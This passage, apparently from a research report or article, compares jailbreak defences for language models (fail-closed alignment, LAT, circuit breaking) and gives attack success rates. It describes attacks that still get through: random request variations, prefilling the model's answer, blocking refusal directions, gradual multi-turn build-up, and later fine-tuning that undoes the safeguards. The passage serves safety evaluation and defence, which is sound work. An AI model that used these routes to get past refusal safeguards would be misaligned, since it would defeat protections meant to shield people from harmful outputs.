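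Fail-closed alignment also protects unevenly against other kinds of attack. When Coalson and Hong allowed 7,200 random variations of each request, it reduced the share of requests for which at least one variation succeeded from 98% to 14% in Llama 2 7B, and from 82% to 12% in Gemma 2 2B. The reduced rates are still much higher than the models' averages of about 1% in the main test.

They also tested attacks in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. Across five models, the average attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Most of the remaining successes came from a few models. The fail-closed Llama 3 8B still complied at least 83% of the time, although it had done best in the main test, with an average attack success rate of 0.5% across the six kinds of jailbreak.

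LAT has a similar gap. It reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks against Llama 3 8B to 2.0%, but the rate was 37.5% when Coalson and Hong blocked the directions that control refusal. Fail-closed alignment lowered this to 8.5%, which is less surprising because it trains the model to refuse with such directions blocked.

The way Coalson and Hong chose the fail-closed models may have improved even the main test results. They saved a version after each round and chose the one that best resisted five of the six kinds of jailbreak on a separate set of requests. They had made those jailbreaks for the original models, so this does not amount to training on the test.

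These experiments suggest that fine-tuning on attacks protects better than fine-tuning on safe examples alone, but mainly against attacks in a single message. Many of these attacks work by preventing the model from starting to refuse, so one defence can stop several of them. An attack that builds up to the request gradually, or starts after the point where the model would normally refuse, may avoid that defence.

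Later fine-tuning is a harder test because it changes the defence itself. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, and in Guo and colleagues', 100 harmless examples undid most of the extra refusal training. A company that controls the weights can retrain and retest a model after each customer adapts it, or use a method such as SafeHold throughout, but someone who downloads the weights to misuse them has no reason to do either.
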